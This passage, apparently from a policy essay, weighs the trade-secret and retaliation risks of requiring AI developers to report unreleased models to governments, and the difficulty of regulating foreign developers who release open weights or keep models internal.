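### Trade secrets and retaliation

Developers can reasonably object that a government holding reports on every unreleased model would attract spies. The risk grows if agencies share the reports, as New York's law allows. But developers can report most of the useful information without revealing their secrets. A regulator can learn that a model helped testers break into computer networks without learning how the company trained it. The most sensitive details could stay in the developer's building, where auditors could read them.

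Other governments might retaliate by asking the same of American companies. If the United States makes Chinese developers report every model they use in Hangzhou before they can sell in the American market, China can demand reports on what American developers are testing in San Francisco. The American government would be unlikely to welcome that. It has put trade pressure on the EU to soften its digital rules, so a smaller country that asked American developers about their internal models could expect a hostile response.

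A country can limit this risk by asking foreign and domestic developers the same questions, and only about serious dangers. It could also accept a report that a trusted foreign regulator had already checked. This would work better between Britain and the United States than between the United States and China. An agreement between the United States and China would probably have to begin with much less, such as notifying each other of serious accidents.

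### Developers who never sell in the country

Some foreign developers have no sales to lose. A Chinese company, for example, might release a model's weights for anyone to download for free. California's definition of deployment covers this, because it includes making a model available to others without requiring payment. But a company with no staff or property in California could ignore a fine. The state could pressure websites that host the weights, but this would take a useful model away from local researchers while people elsewhere continued to download it.

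A foreign company or government that keeps its model entirely to itself is even harder to influence. This isn't regulatory arbitrage. A medical regulator can usually leave such cases to the other country, because a drug taken only in China harms people only in China, but an AI model used only in China could still break into a computer in Ohio. Domestic disclosure rules do nothing about that danger, so the United States would have to rely on intelligence, chip controls, better-defended computers and whatever information the two governments agree to share.
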